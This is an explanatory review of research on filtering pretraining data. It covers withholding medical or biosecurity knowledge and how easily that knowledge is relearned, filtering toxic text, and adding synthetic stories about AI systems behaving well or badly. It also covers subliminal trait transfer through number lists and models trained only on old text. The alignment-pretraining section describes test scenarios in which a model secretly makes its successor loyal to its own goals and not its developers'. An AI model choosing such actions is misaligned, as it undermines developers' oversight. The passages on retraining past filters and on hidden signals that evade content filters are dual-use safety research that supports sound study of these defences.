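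When Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one, the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much text as the unlearned model. The model with loss masking needed 3 times as much, and the one with removal needed 13 times as much. A model thousands of times behind in pretraining compute can therefore catch up with a fairly small amount of new text, perhaps because it has already learned English, chemistry and a lot of biology.

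O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on up to 305 million tokens of papers about the withheld subject. They report that the filtered models resisted all of this training, and that filtering withstood more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining. They did not report how much training a filtered model would need to catch up completely. They acknowledge that 305 million tokens is not very much. It is about 0.06% of the pretraining data, and anyone who can train a model for a hundred steps can probably train it for thousands. They expect the real obstacle to be getting enough good data. Building the WMDP exams and the accompanying collections of papers cost over $200,000, even though they are only harmless proxies for dangerous knowledge.

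Training on unrelated text tests more cleanly whether the knowledge is absent. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a subject. The articles were not about biology, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores.

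Newer work suggests that the amount of text a model needs to relearn a subject is an imperfect measure of its ignorance, because the amount can also reflect resistance to learning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on a corpus without medicine and, at intervals during pretraining, also pushed their weights away from medical knowledge. At one billion weights, such a model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up as a model with filtering alone. The filtered model already lacked medical knowledge, so that lack can hardly explain the difference. The extra training must have left the weights in a state from which medicine is harder to learn.

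### Supplying the missing information in the prompt

A model pretrained without a subject can still answer questions about it using text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of papers on the withheld subject and had a language model write a question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert who had not seen the abstract and trivial for one who had. The filtered models did well when the prompt contained the abstract, much like the unfiltered ones.

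This fits the idea that the filter removed facts but left general reading skills intact. The model still trained on more than 90% of the documents, including a lot of other science, and could learn from them how to find an answer in a technical paragraph. But the test was easy by design. A model that can pick the right sentence out of an abstract may still be unable to follow a long argument that assumes knowledge of the rest of the subject, or to notice that the source is wrong. Both tasks require the expert knowledge that the filter removed.

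Token filtering might do more damage here, since it removes the vocabulary as well. Rathi and Radford noticed that their filtered models repeated medical words from a question but almost always misused them. This does not quite test reading, because the questions did not explain the words.

Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, and the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. No combination they tried worked against someone who both retrained the model and supplied the text. They also point out that a user who can look up the information for the model could simply read it, so the model may not add much. A developer that keeps its model's weights private can even benefit from the model's ability to use supplied text, because it could give only trusted users a version connected to a database of the withheld material.

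### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

Some researchers worry that filtering a subject out of training will make a model harder to control on that subject, because the model cannot recognise it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer all others. The model with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and was no more likely to refuse ordinary requests. The model with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

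Their explanation is that a model with token removal only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is easy. If so, it should have trouble telling one unfamiliar topic from another, and they found that it did. A simple classifier that read the internal activity of a small filtered model could separate medical text from other text about as well as it could with an unfiltered model, but it was much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse the whole withheld subject, but not easily to refuse some parts of it and discuss others. (Filters for toxic text have had the opposite effect on control, and the next section takes them up.)

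### What developers say they filter

In Anthropic's *Enhancing model safety through pretraining data filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues used classifiers to find and remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford cite this work and *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that document filtering suppresses such knowledge effectively and robustly.

Developers reveal much less about the models they release. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how they judged the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is somewhat more specific. It leaves filters for particular kinds of harm to future models, but lists sexual and other "not safe for work" content and sensitive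 personal data among the things removed before training, which is much more limited than withholding a whole science.

Developers have also filtered the training data of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. These models are a useful case because the developers withheld the material they actually worry about, not a stand-in for it. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. ESM3-open's data excludes a large set of viral proteins. As a result, ESM3-open became substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly any worse for other proteins.

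### From small models to the frontier

The largest language model in these filtering experiments has 6.9 billion weights and is clearly not a leading system. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the unfiltered one could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and they did not aim to compete even with other models of that size.

The slowdown grew at every step from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, which is a reason to expect it to keep growing in larger models. If it does, filtering would work best on the largest models, which matter most. However, the compute needed to relearn the subject, measured as a share of pretraining compute, fell as Rathi and Radford's models grew. It fell even faster for unlearning, which is why they present the result as a success for filtering. But someone who wanted to restore the subject would care more about the fall than about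 the comparison with unlearning.

The slowdown could also start to shrink with scale if very large models can learn from the few samples that a filter misses, as Rathi and Radford fear. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri and Duchi, 2026) gives some indirect support for this. They studied filters meant to remove low-quality text, not to withhold a subject, and found that large enough models can extract useful information even from very noisy data. A model that can do this may also make good use of a few leaked documents.

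The number of documents that get past a filter also grows with the corpus. Suppose that one document in 1,000 is about the withheld subject and the filter catches 98% of those. About 8,200 would get through in a corpus of 410 million documents, and 82,000 in one ten times as large. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* did catch 98% of relevant documents in tests, but that figure mostly reflects scientific papers like those its terms were drawn from. The blocklist had already flagged every web page in the test set, so the test could not measure how many relevant pages it had missed. Larger models also make labeling harder, because there are fewer models with more knowledge to label their training data. Rathi and Radford used labels from systems far more capable than the ones they were training, which a developer at the frontier cannot do.

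Another problem is that proxy subjects such as medicine and virology may be easier to isolate than dangerous abilities, because they have distinctive vocabularies and exam boards have already settled roughly what belongs to them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely bound up with useful ones, as attacking computer systems is with defending them. Attack and defense draw on much the same knowledge, so a filter that removed one would presumably damage the other. The paper also lists as open whether dangerous abilities can arise from data that has passed a filter, since models can sometimes draw conclusions from hints scattered over many documents.

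Knowing a subject is also different from being able to use that knowledge. The classifiers in these experiments look for text that contains the knowledge, but the text that contributes most to an ability may not mention the subject at all. The exams also mostly test recall. A frontier model that can reason at length might work out some of what it was never taught, which a model with 1.8 billion weights is very unlikely to do. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still be worthwhile in that case, because the model would have to write out much of this reasoning, making it easier for a monitoring system to notice.

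The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering is effective against some unwanted capabilities, but that filters are expensive at scale, make mistakes and can lower the quality of the data. It also says that researchers do not yet fully understand how training data produce capabilities, and that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

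## Experiments that filter out behaviour rather than knowledge

Unlike a science, a tone, attitude or habit has no vocabulary of its own for a filter to remove. A corpus without insults still contains the words used in insults, along with plenty of disagreement and mockery, so a model still trains on the parts of an insult even if no document combines them.

A behaviour also takes less information to specify than a fact. If a filter removes an eight-digit number, a learner needs about 27 bits to recover it and has one chance in 100 million of guessing it. Choosing whether to be polite or rude, or whether to help with a request or refuse, takes closer to one bit, which a short prompt or a little fine-tuning can supply. Filtering therefore probably changes how often a behaviour appears unprompted but does little to stop someone from bringing it back.

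### Toxic text in pretraining

Developers have long removed toxic text from pretraining data so that their models will produce less of it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that this filtering made models worse at identifying toxic text and lowered their scores on most kinds of question answering. A developer who looked only at the pretrained model would therefore have to choose between less toxic output and greater capability.

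Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether the choice changes when developers also correct the model after pretraining. They trained a model with about a billion weights on some 20 billion tokens from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They trained others on the same text plus enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. All the models were trained on the same amount of clean text, so none of the differences between them can be due to a lack of it.

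The researchers tried several ways of making the models less toxic. These included a prompt asking for respectful text and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. They also tried steering, which involves finding a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushing the activity towards the harmless side while the model generates text. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' output on one standard set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

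| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained partly on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained only on clean text, but it was less toxic after each type of correction. With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. It rose at higher proportions but stayed below that of the model trained only on clean text. Li and colleagues do not recommend 10% as a general rule, since the best proportion probably depends on the model and the data.

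Strong steering also damages the model's predictions of ordinary text, and it damaged the 4chan model more, so a fairer comparison takes this damage into account. The weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model (16.3 against 19.8) and predicted ordinary text better. On a second set of prompts, however, the two models were nearly equal at the stronger settings. When steering had done about the same damage to both, the clean model scored 13.3 and the 4chan model 14.3.

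Li and colleagues think that exposure to toxic text helps because it gives toxicity a more distinct representation inside the model. Suppose that each concept $i$ corresponds to a direction $v_i$ of length 1 in the model's internal activity. They define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Pushing the activity by an amount $c$ against direction $v_i$ also changes it by $-c\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$ along direction $v_j$. If toxicity overlaps heavily with informal speech, for example, suppressing toxicity also suppresses informal speech. In a tiny artificial network, patterns that were rare in training overlapped more with others, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap. In the real models, simple classifiers applied to the internal activity recognised toxic text better after training with 4chan data. The average gain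 was only about one percentage point, but the classifiers did especially well at more places in the network, and steering acts at those places.

The opposite happened with medicine, where removing the vocabulary made it easier to train a model to refuse the subject, because the model could identify it from unfamiliar words alone.

### Safety pretraining

Maini and colleagues (2025) combined several safety measures during pretraining in *Safety Pretraining*, including removing and rewriting harmful documents. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, reports that such combinations can make models substantially more robust.

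Filtering alone has a weaker record. O'Brien and colleagues point out that, after the same safety fine-tuning, Maini's filtered models were sometimes easier to attack with certain prompts than unfiltered models. In further tests on Maini's models, they found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. A prompt containing examples of the unwanted behaviour could also bring it out.

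Maini's team and Li's team both suggested that a model may have to represent harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues accept this only for what they call propensities, such as toxicity, willingness to help with harmful requests or adherence to a set of principles. A model can exhibit these without precise knowledge. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents can make a model durably ignorant of those facts.

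They offer this distinction as speculation. It fits the results so far, but it rests on comparing experiments that used different models, filters and attacks. None of these studies removed both a subject and a behaviour from the same corpus and then compared how much training it took to restore each. Some cases are also mixed, such as skilled manipulation, which is a propensity but presumably requires a good deal of knowledge about people.

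Sam and colleagues introduced safety measures at the start of pretraining, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. Under ordinary sampling, the later starts often produced the most robust models, particularly after harmless fine-tuning. Starting at the beginning worked better for methods that steer the output towards safe text during generation. Internal classifiers also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in models where the measures started early.

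### Texts about AI systems

The web contains a lot of text about AI systems, from technical papers on deception to novels about murderous computers. Some researchers worry that a model trained on this text will behave like the AIs it describes when told that it is an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

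One model was trained on data filtered to exclude documents about AI and documents that mention other intelligent non-human characters in a negative light. The filter removed 9.3% of the main pretraining data. Two other models were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One of these two received stories, articles and papers in which AI systems behave badly, and the other received similar texts in which they behave well.

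Each test question describes a high-stakes situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The researchers wrote synthetic documents for the situations in one set of questions but not for those in the other. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the misaligned action, the one that goes against what its developers want.

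| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51 | 40 |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9 | 6 |

Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model was therefore close to indifferent, and the increase to 51% does not show that the added stories made a model prefer bad behaviour. The stories had no effect on the second set of questions. The evidence that training on texts about AI affects behaviour comes mainly from the other two models, especially the one with good examples.

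Its score of 6% on the second set suggests that the effect generalises, because the synthetic documents did not cover those questions. The generalisation is still fairly close, since the same language model wrote both sets of questions from writings on AI safety, and both use the same two-option format. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that realistic tests would require long tasks and tool use, which models of this size cannot manage.

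### Removing bad examples and adding good ones

Adding good examples lowered the misalignment score by 36 points on the first set of questions, compared with 14 for filtering. Combining the two was no better than adding good examples alone. One reason may be that good examples were scarce to begin with, and filtering doesn't add any. Suppose a corpus has nine texts about badly behaved AI systems for every one about a well-behaved system. Removing two thirds of the bad texts still leaves them ahead by three to one. Adding 26 good texts for each existing one instead puts the good texts ahead by three to one.

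But the filter in this experiment removed most text about AI, favourable or not, so the model's choice between the two actions depended on what it had learned about people, companies and other agents. The synthetic documents showed an AI system in the same kind of situation. Many also described the system considering the bad action and explained why it chose not to take it. The model with good examples was therefore trained on a good deal of text about bad behaviour, as Li's models were, but that text made clear which action the AI took.

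Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, kept harmful documents in the training data and added reflections on them. A classifier identified these documents, which contained 5.5% of the tokens, and another language model wrote a first-person reflection on each, based on a written set of values. It also wrote reflections for an equal amount of harmless text. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added about half a percent to the training data. In a comparison model, the researchers switched off the loss on all the harmful documents, which has much the same effect as deleting them.

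All the models then went through the same fine-tuning. At three billion weights, every model trained with reflections resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) better than the filtered model and the untreated one. On moral dilemmas that the training did not target, only the models that received reflections from the start of pretraining made better choices.

The fine-tuning replies used the same reflective voice, which gave the annotated models an advantage. When Minder and colleagues used ordinary replies instead, the benefits shrank. So the reflections are not enough without later training that connects the assistant with the character that wrote them.

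### Whether the effect survives later training

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on over two million conversations and then applied DPO with 270,000 pairs of replies. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. The model trained on stories about bad AI behaviour also ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier for later training to target, which would fit the results on toxic text.

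Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as including them throughout. The misalignment rate after fine-tuning was 15% for the late version and 13% for the full one, even though the late version used a tenth as much synthetic text. In the dilemmas Minder's team used, by contrast, models with reflections from the start did better than a model that received the same reflections at the end, and the gap grew from about 4 points to 19 with a larger model and more data. For jailbreaks, late reflections worked at least as well. Late training may be enough for behaviour close to what the added text demonstrates, while broader values take longer to establish, but this is a guess, because the two teams used very different texts and tests.

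Both teams' later training mostly left the added values unchallenged. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested later training that does challenge them. They used models of up to about 110 billion weights in a fictional setting where the model picks a ship for a trading run. Some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All then received 8,192 fine-tuning examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. In later tests where the motives conflicted, the models trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time.

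They then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, although the model had trained on 190 million tokens about the charter. The model lost its disposition to follow the charter but still knew what it said. It could recite the rules, and it said it preferred them to profit about as often as before.

A Bayesian learner would do the same, because the ambiguous examples leave the odds unchanged and all the others favour profit. If each of those others were only 1.1 times as probable under the profit motive, 164 of them would multiply the odds in favour of profit by about six million. Earlier documents can settle a choice that later training leaves open, but they are unlikely to outweigh even a small amount of consistent evidence against them.

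The effect was limited even for rules that later training did not cover. Baines and colleagues demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules in fine-tuning. On the other two, the documents about the charter raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two rules but contained no examples of anyone following them.

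### Subliminal learning

In all these experiments, the text that influenced the model was at least about the behaviour. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can acquire a trait from text that has nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on models with public weights, in four steps:

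1. A "teacher" model receives a hidden instruction, for example that it loves wolves. It then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. A filter deletes every reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

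The student named wolves in up to 50% of its answers with the model's default system prompt (the standing instruction given before a conversation), compared with 9% before training. When the system prompt introduced the student as ChatGPT in both training and testing, the figure reached 98%. Cloud's filter removed between 23% and 38% of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), but the student still picked up the trait from the numbers that remained.

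The effect is fragile, however. Nief's student models were trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Transfer depended heavily on the size of the correction, called its rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead, and mostly disappeared when the student was tested with a different system prompt from the one used in training. Nief and colleagues think that the student could fit the numbers by memorising how often each occurs, but that at some ranks it instead finds a solution in which those frequencies are linked to the animal.

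### Why a shared starting point matters

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments with numbers, the student usually picked up the teacher's traits only when both were the same model, such as GPT-4.1. They also proved a theorem that helps explain this.

Let teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and let training move the teacher to $\theta_0+\delta$, where $\delta$ is small. Now train the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. With a squared-error loss and a step size of $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes the student's weights by

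$$\Delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student's step is therefore never away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through one small step that reduced some loss $L$, so that $\delta=-\varepsilon\nabla L$. The student's step then changes $L$ by about

$$\nabla L\cdot\Delta=-\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\le 0$$

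and imitating the teacher on numbers makes the student slightly better at the task that gave the teacher its love of wolves. If the student starts from other weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides $\delta$, and the argument fails.

The theorem concerns very small steps and gives only the direction of the change, not its size, so it is compatible with Nief's failures. It also doesn't strictly cover their experiments, because their teachers got the trait from an instruction rather than from a change of weights. Nature Asia, summarising the 2026 *Nature* version of Cloud's study, notes that the mechanism is still unclear and that the traits were simple.

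Models may also need a shared start only when the training data consists of numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites an experiment in which ordinary text carried a trait between models with different architectures. Such text can contain opinions and phrasing that mean much the same to any model, which would make it more like the indirect evidence in the grammar experiments.

### What a content filter cannot detect

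A content filter checks what each document is about, but no single list of numbers contains a noticeable trace of wolves. If the teacher's trait raises the frequency of one number from 1% to 1.1%, each number provides on average about 0.00007 bits of evidence for the trait. A list of ten provides less than a thousandth of a bit, but 10,000 such lists provide about 7 bits, enough to shift the odds by a factor of roughly 130. Training combines this evidence across lists, which a filter that checks one list at a time cannot do.

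The order of the numbers seems to matter as well as their frequency. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers within each reply, or paraphrasing the data, destroyed the effect. A developer could therefore disrupt the signal without being able to interpret it, at least where the exact wording of the data does not matter.

Someone without access to the model could not identify the trait from the lists, even with a perfect statistical analysis. The analysis could show that certain numbers are too common, but only that model's weights link those numbers to wolves. Testing the trained student is more promising, though testers have to look beyond the trait they expect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, and some of Nief's wolf-trained students named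 the wolverine.

Developers increasingly fine-tune models on text that other models wrote, and they commonly check it for unwanted content first. Subliminal learning is a reason to also check which model wrote it, especially when that model is an earlier version of the one in training. The danger from number lists and similar data is probably smaller in pretraining, because a new model starts from random weights, which it doesn't share with the model that wrote the text.

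## Models trained on old text and tests of rediscovery

A cutoff date is a blunter filter than any in the earlier experiments. Rathi and Radford had to decide, token by token, what counted as medicine and what counted as biology. Training a model only on text from before 1931 requires no such decisions, because the date excludes everything later, including the reviews, summaries and jokes in which later writers would have left traces of a discovery. Researchers can also test a historical-cutoff model, also called a vintage model, on discoveries that people are known to have made from similar material.

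Telling a current model to pretend it is in the past is a poor substitute for training one on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper about using vintage models to study how people think, warns that such a prompt does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is connected to the question only through cause and effect. For instance, a modern model playing an investor in 1928 may express unusual worry about the stock market because its training data covers the 1929 crash.

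### Hassabis's question about general relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) repeats his question as an example of what researchers might test with vintage models.

Much of the groundwork for general relativity was in print by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and argued that nobody in a small closed box can distinguish gravity from acceleration. Astronomers had known for about fifty years that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. General relativity is therefore closer to the deleted theorem than to the deleted lottery number, although it doesn't follow from this earlier work by logic alone.

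The corpora researchers have built probably lack some of the physics and mathematics behind general relativity. They are almost entirely in English, whereas Einstein wrote in German and the calculus he needed had appeared in a long paper in French. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, collected to train a model called TypewriterLM. Scientific papers make up 0.13% of that corpus, though some of the books are also about science. If a model like this failed to find general relativity, the reason might be that its training data didn't include the necessary physics.

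Michael Hla trained a model called GPT-1900 on text from before 1900 and tested it on the physics that came next. He then taught the model to follow instructions using replies that, according to Luo and colleagues, modern language models had written freely. Those replies may have taught it some twentieth-century physics, or at least a modern way of framing physics questions, so one cannot credit a good answer to the old text alone.

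The result of any such test also depends on how much the prompt reveals. A prompt writer might describe the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and ask what this implies about light. The writer has then already picked one experiment out of thousands, and knowing which one to worry about was a good part of Einstein's achievement. Scoring is difficult too, because Newton had proposed that light consists of particles, and a model trained on nineteenth-century books may say the same without having discovered anything. A strict grader would require the specific claim that the energy of each particle depends on the light's frequency and not on its brightness.

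### talkie and its web-trained twin

The model that Levine and colleagues released in April 2026, talkie, has 13 billion weights. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States. (This makes talkie useless for Hassabis's test, since its corpus covers fifteen years of writing about general relativity.)

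They also trained a twin on FineWeb, a large collection of modern web pages. According to talkie-lm, the team's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the twin has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of compute. Without a comparison like this, one could not tell whether talkie fails at a task because it was trained on old text or because any model of its size and training compute would fail.

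On average, talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests. The two were similar in basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie was well behind on knowledge questions. Many of those questions concern things that did not exist in 1930, and removing the anachronistic ones roughly halved the gap.

So the cutoff date explains about half the gap in an uninteresting way. Levine and colleagues suspect the rest comes from the subjects old publications cover and from bad transcription. Every text in the corpus began on paper, and software had to convert the scanned pages into text (optical character recognition, or OCR). One page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* came out with "Cit4" for "City" and long runs of stray punctuation. In controlled experiments, models trained on conventional OCR reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the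 same compute. Cleaning up the errors with simple rules raised this to 70%.

Equal compute therefore did not give the two models an equal chance to learn, because the twin's web pages were digital from the start. A fairer control would be a third model trained on web text with scanning errors added. The performance gap between this model and the twin would estimate the damage done by the errors, while any gap between it and talkie would reflect the difference in date and subject matter.

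The researchers also tested how well talkie predicted later events. They calculated its loss, in bits per byte, on nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from a *New York Times* feature. The loss rose after the cutoff, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in three vintage models on a set of 2,344 events, while a modern model's loss stayed about flat. However, a high loss on a description of a 1960 event may mean that the event was hard to foresee, or just that the names and vocabulary are new.

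### Writing Python from examples in the prompt

Neither Python nor anything like it existed by 1930, so Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could pick up the language from a prompt. They used HumanEval, a set of short exercises in which the model writes a function from its name and an English description. The prompt also contained some randomly chosen Python functions as examples. The researchers gave each model 100 attempts at every exercise and counted the exercise as solved if any attempt was right.

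The vintage models did far worse than modern models of the same design, whose web data includes code. The vintage models improved slowly but steadily with size. Each of their correct answers was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

The researchers' favourite example is an exercise in which the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. Talkie copied the first function and changed one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, since the corpus surely includes plenty of arithmetic and some discussion of ciphers, and the exercise names the two functions "encode" and "decode". But talkie could also have succeeded by luck, because it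 had 100 attempts. With that many, a success rate of 0.7% per attempt gives an even chance of solving an exercise, and a model that mostly copied the example with an occasional random change would sometimes make the right one. Counting how often talkie makes other one-character changes would help to decide between the two explanations.

The model did not rediscover Python, because the prompt contained direct evidence of it. Training on old text gave the model only the ability to use that evidence.

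### Fine-tuning talkie to repair software

Fine-tuning can supply much more direct evidence than a prompt. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the Hugging Face user ricdomolm describes training the base model on 100,000 step-by-step records of another system repairing software. The test used 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced the original version of this benchmark, in which a model receives a real program and a real report of a fault, and has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests. In five runs, the fine-tuned talkie solved 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16 of the tasks, an average of 4.48%.

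For comparison, the same user gave the twin the same fine-tuning, and ricdomolm reports in *talkie-web-coder* that it solved 31, 23 and 23 tasks in three runs, an average of 5.75%. Pretraining on modern web pages therefore added about six solved tasks out of 446. Even this difference is uncertain, because it comes largely from the run with 31, and the twin's other two runs only equalled talkie's best.

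The withheld century may have mattered little, since the fine-tuning was small next to pretraining. A similar project, *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025), used 400,000 such records, or about 5.5 billion tokens. If talkie's records were of similar length, they came to about 1.4 billion tokens, or half a percent of its pretraining data. A small effect would fit the results on medicine, where a filtered model also caught up after training on comparatively little new text.

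But both models may have been too weak for the difference to appear. Olmedo's two models have only 1.7 and 4 billion weights, yet after fine-tuning they solved 18.6% and 26.8% of SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is loose, because they had four times as many examples, a much more modern starting model and a slightly different set of tasks. Still, it suggests that the twin was poor at programming, in which case nearly matching it was not hard. A test on repairs easy enough for the twin to succeed half the time would be more informative.

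OpenAI reported in February 2026 that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct repairs and that leading models had seen some of its problems during training. Faulty tests should lower both models' scores about equally. Problems that leaked into pretraining could have helped only the twin, so its real advantage may be even smaller than its small lead suggests.

### Later facts in old text

Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction", but building one takes a great deal of filtering, and some later text gets through. talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936. It might have produced his name without later text, since he was already governor of New York by 1930, but it also listed laws that he signed in 1933. The 13-billion-weight version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

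Books catalogued as old can contain later facts because editors add prefaces and footnotes, or because the catalogue date is wrong. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book that gains a new preface in a 1960 edition. Better OCR could add to the problem because the newest transcription systems are built on language models. Levine and colleagues found that these systems tend to insert modern facts into the text, so they had to choose between accepting those insertions and working with garbled transcriptions.

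TypewriterLM has a cutoff of 1913, but it produced information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to the way catalogues date journals. Catalogues date a book by its year of printing, but they can date a journal by the year the series began, so a volume from 1964 could pass the filter if the journal had started before 1913. Such leaks are a particular problem for a test on physics, because new physics appears first in long-running journals.

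To measure leakage more widely, the same team gave several vintage models descriptions of 1,744 historical events and asked them to explain each event and give its year. Another language model graded the answers. A strict pass required the right year and correct information that was not in the question, and a relaxed pass required only the information. The table gives the percentages of strict and relaxed passes.

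| Model | Last year of text | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900, fine-tuned | 1900 | 5.6 to 13.5 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 0.9 to 6.1 | 0.0 to 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM, fine-tuned on 287,860 examples | 1913 | 6.2 to 20.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| talkie, base | 1930 | 2.9 to 8.8 | 0.0 to 0.3 |
| talkie, fine-tuned for conversation | 1930 | 34.5 to 53.3 | 0.0 to 0.9 |

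The low rates in the last column may understate leakage, because this test can detect a leaked fact only if the model can recall it. Even the best model explained only about half of the events from before its cutoff. If it recalled leaked events as often, a rate of 0.9% would imply that about 1.7% of the later events had leaked. The true share could well be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in only a few documents. It could also be lower, because the relaxed standard may sometimes credit a good guess.

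The two rows for talkie illustrate the earlier distinction between knowing something and being disposed to say it. Under the strict standard, fine-tuning for conversation raised recall of old events from 2.9% to 34.5%. Most of that knowledge must already have been in the base model's weights, because the fine-tuning examples came mainly from sources such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. A researcher who tested only the base model for leaks would therefore find very little, even if a lot had leaked.

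A single reply is even weaker evidence. The Decoder reports that talkie, when asked whether a second world war was coming, replied that this was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." The answer reads like the view of someone in 1930 who didn't know the war would come, yet the same model can produce details of that war when asked other questions.

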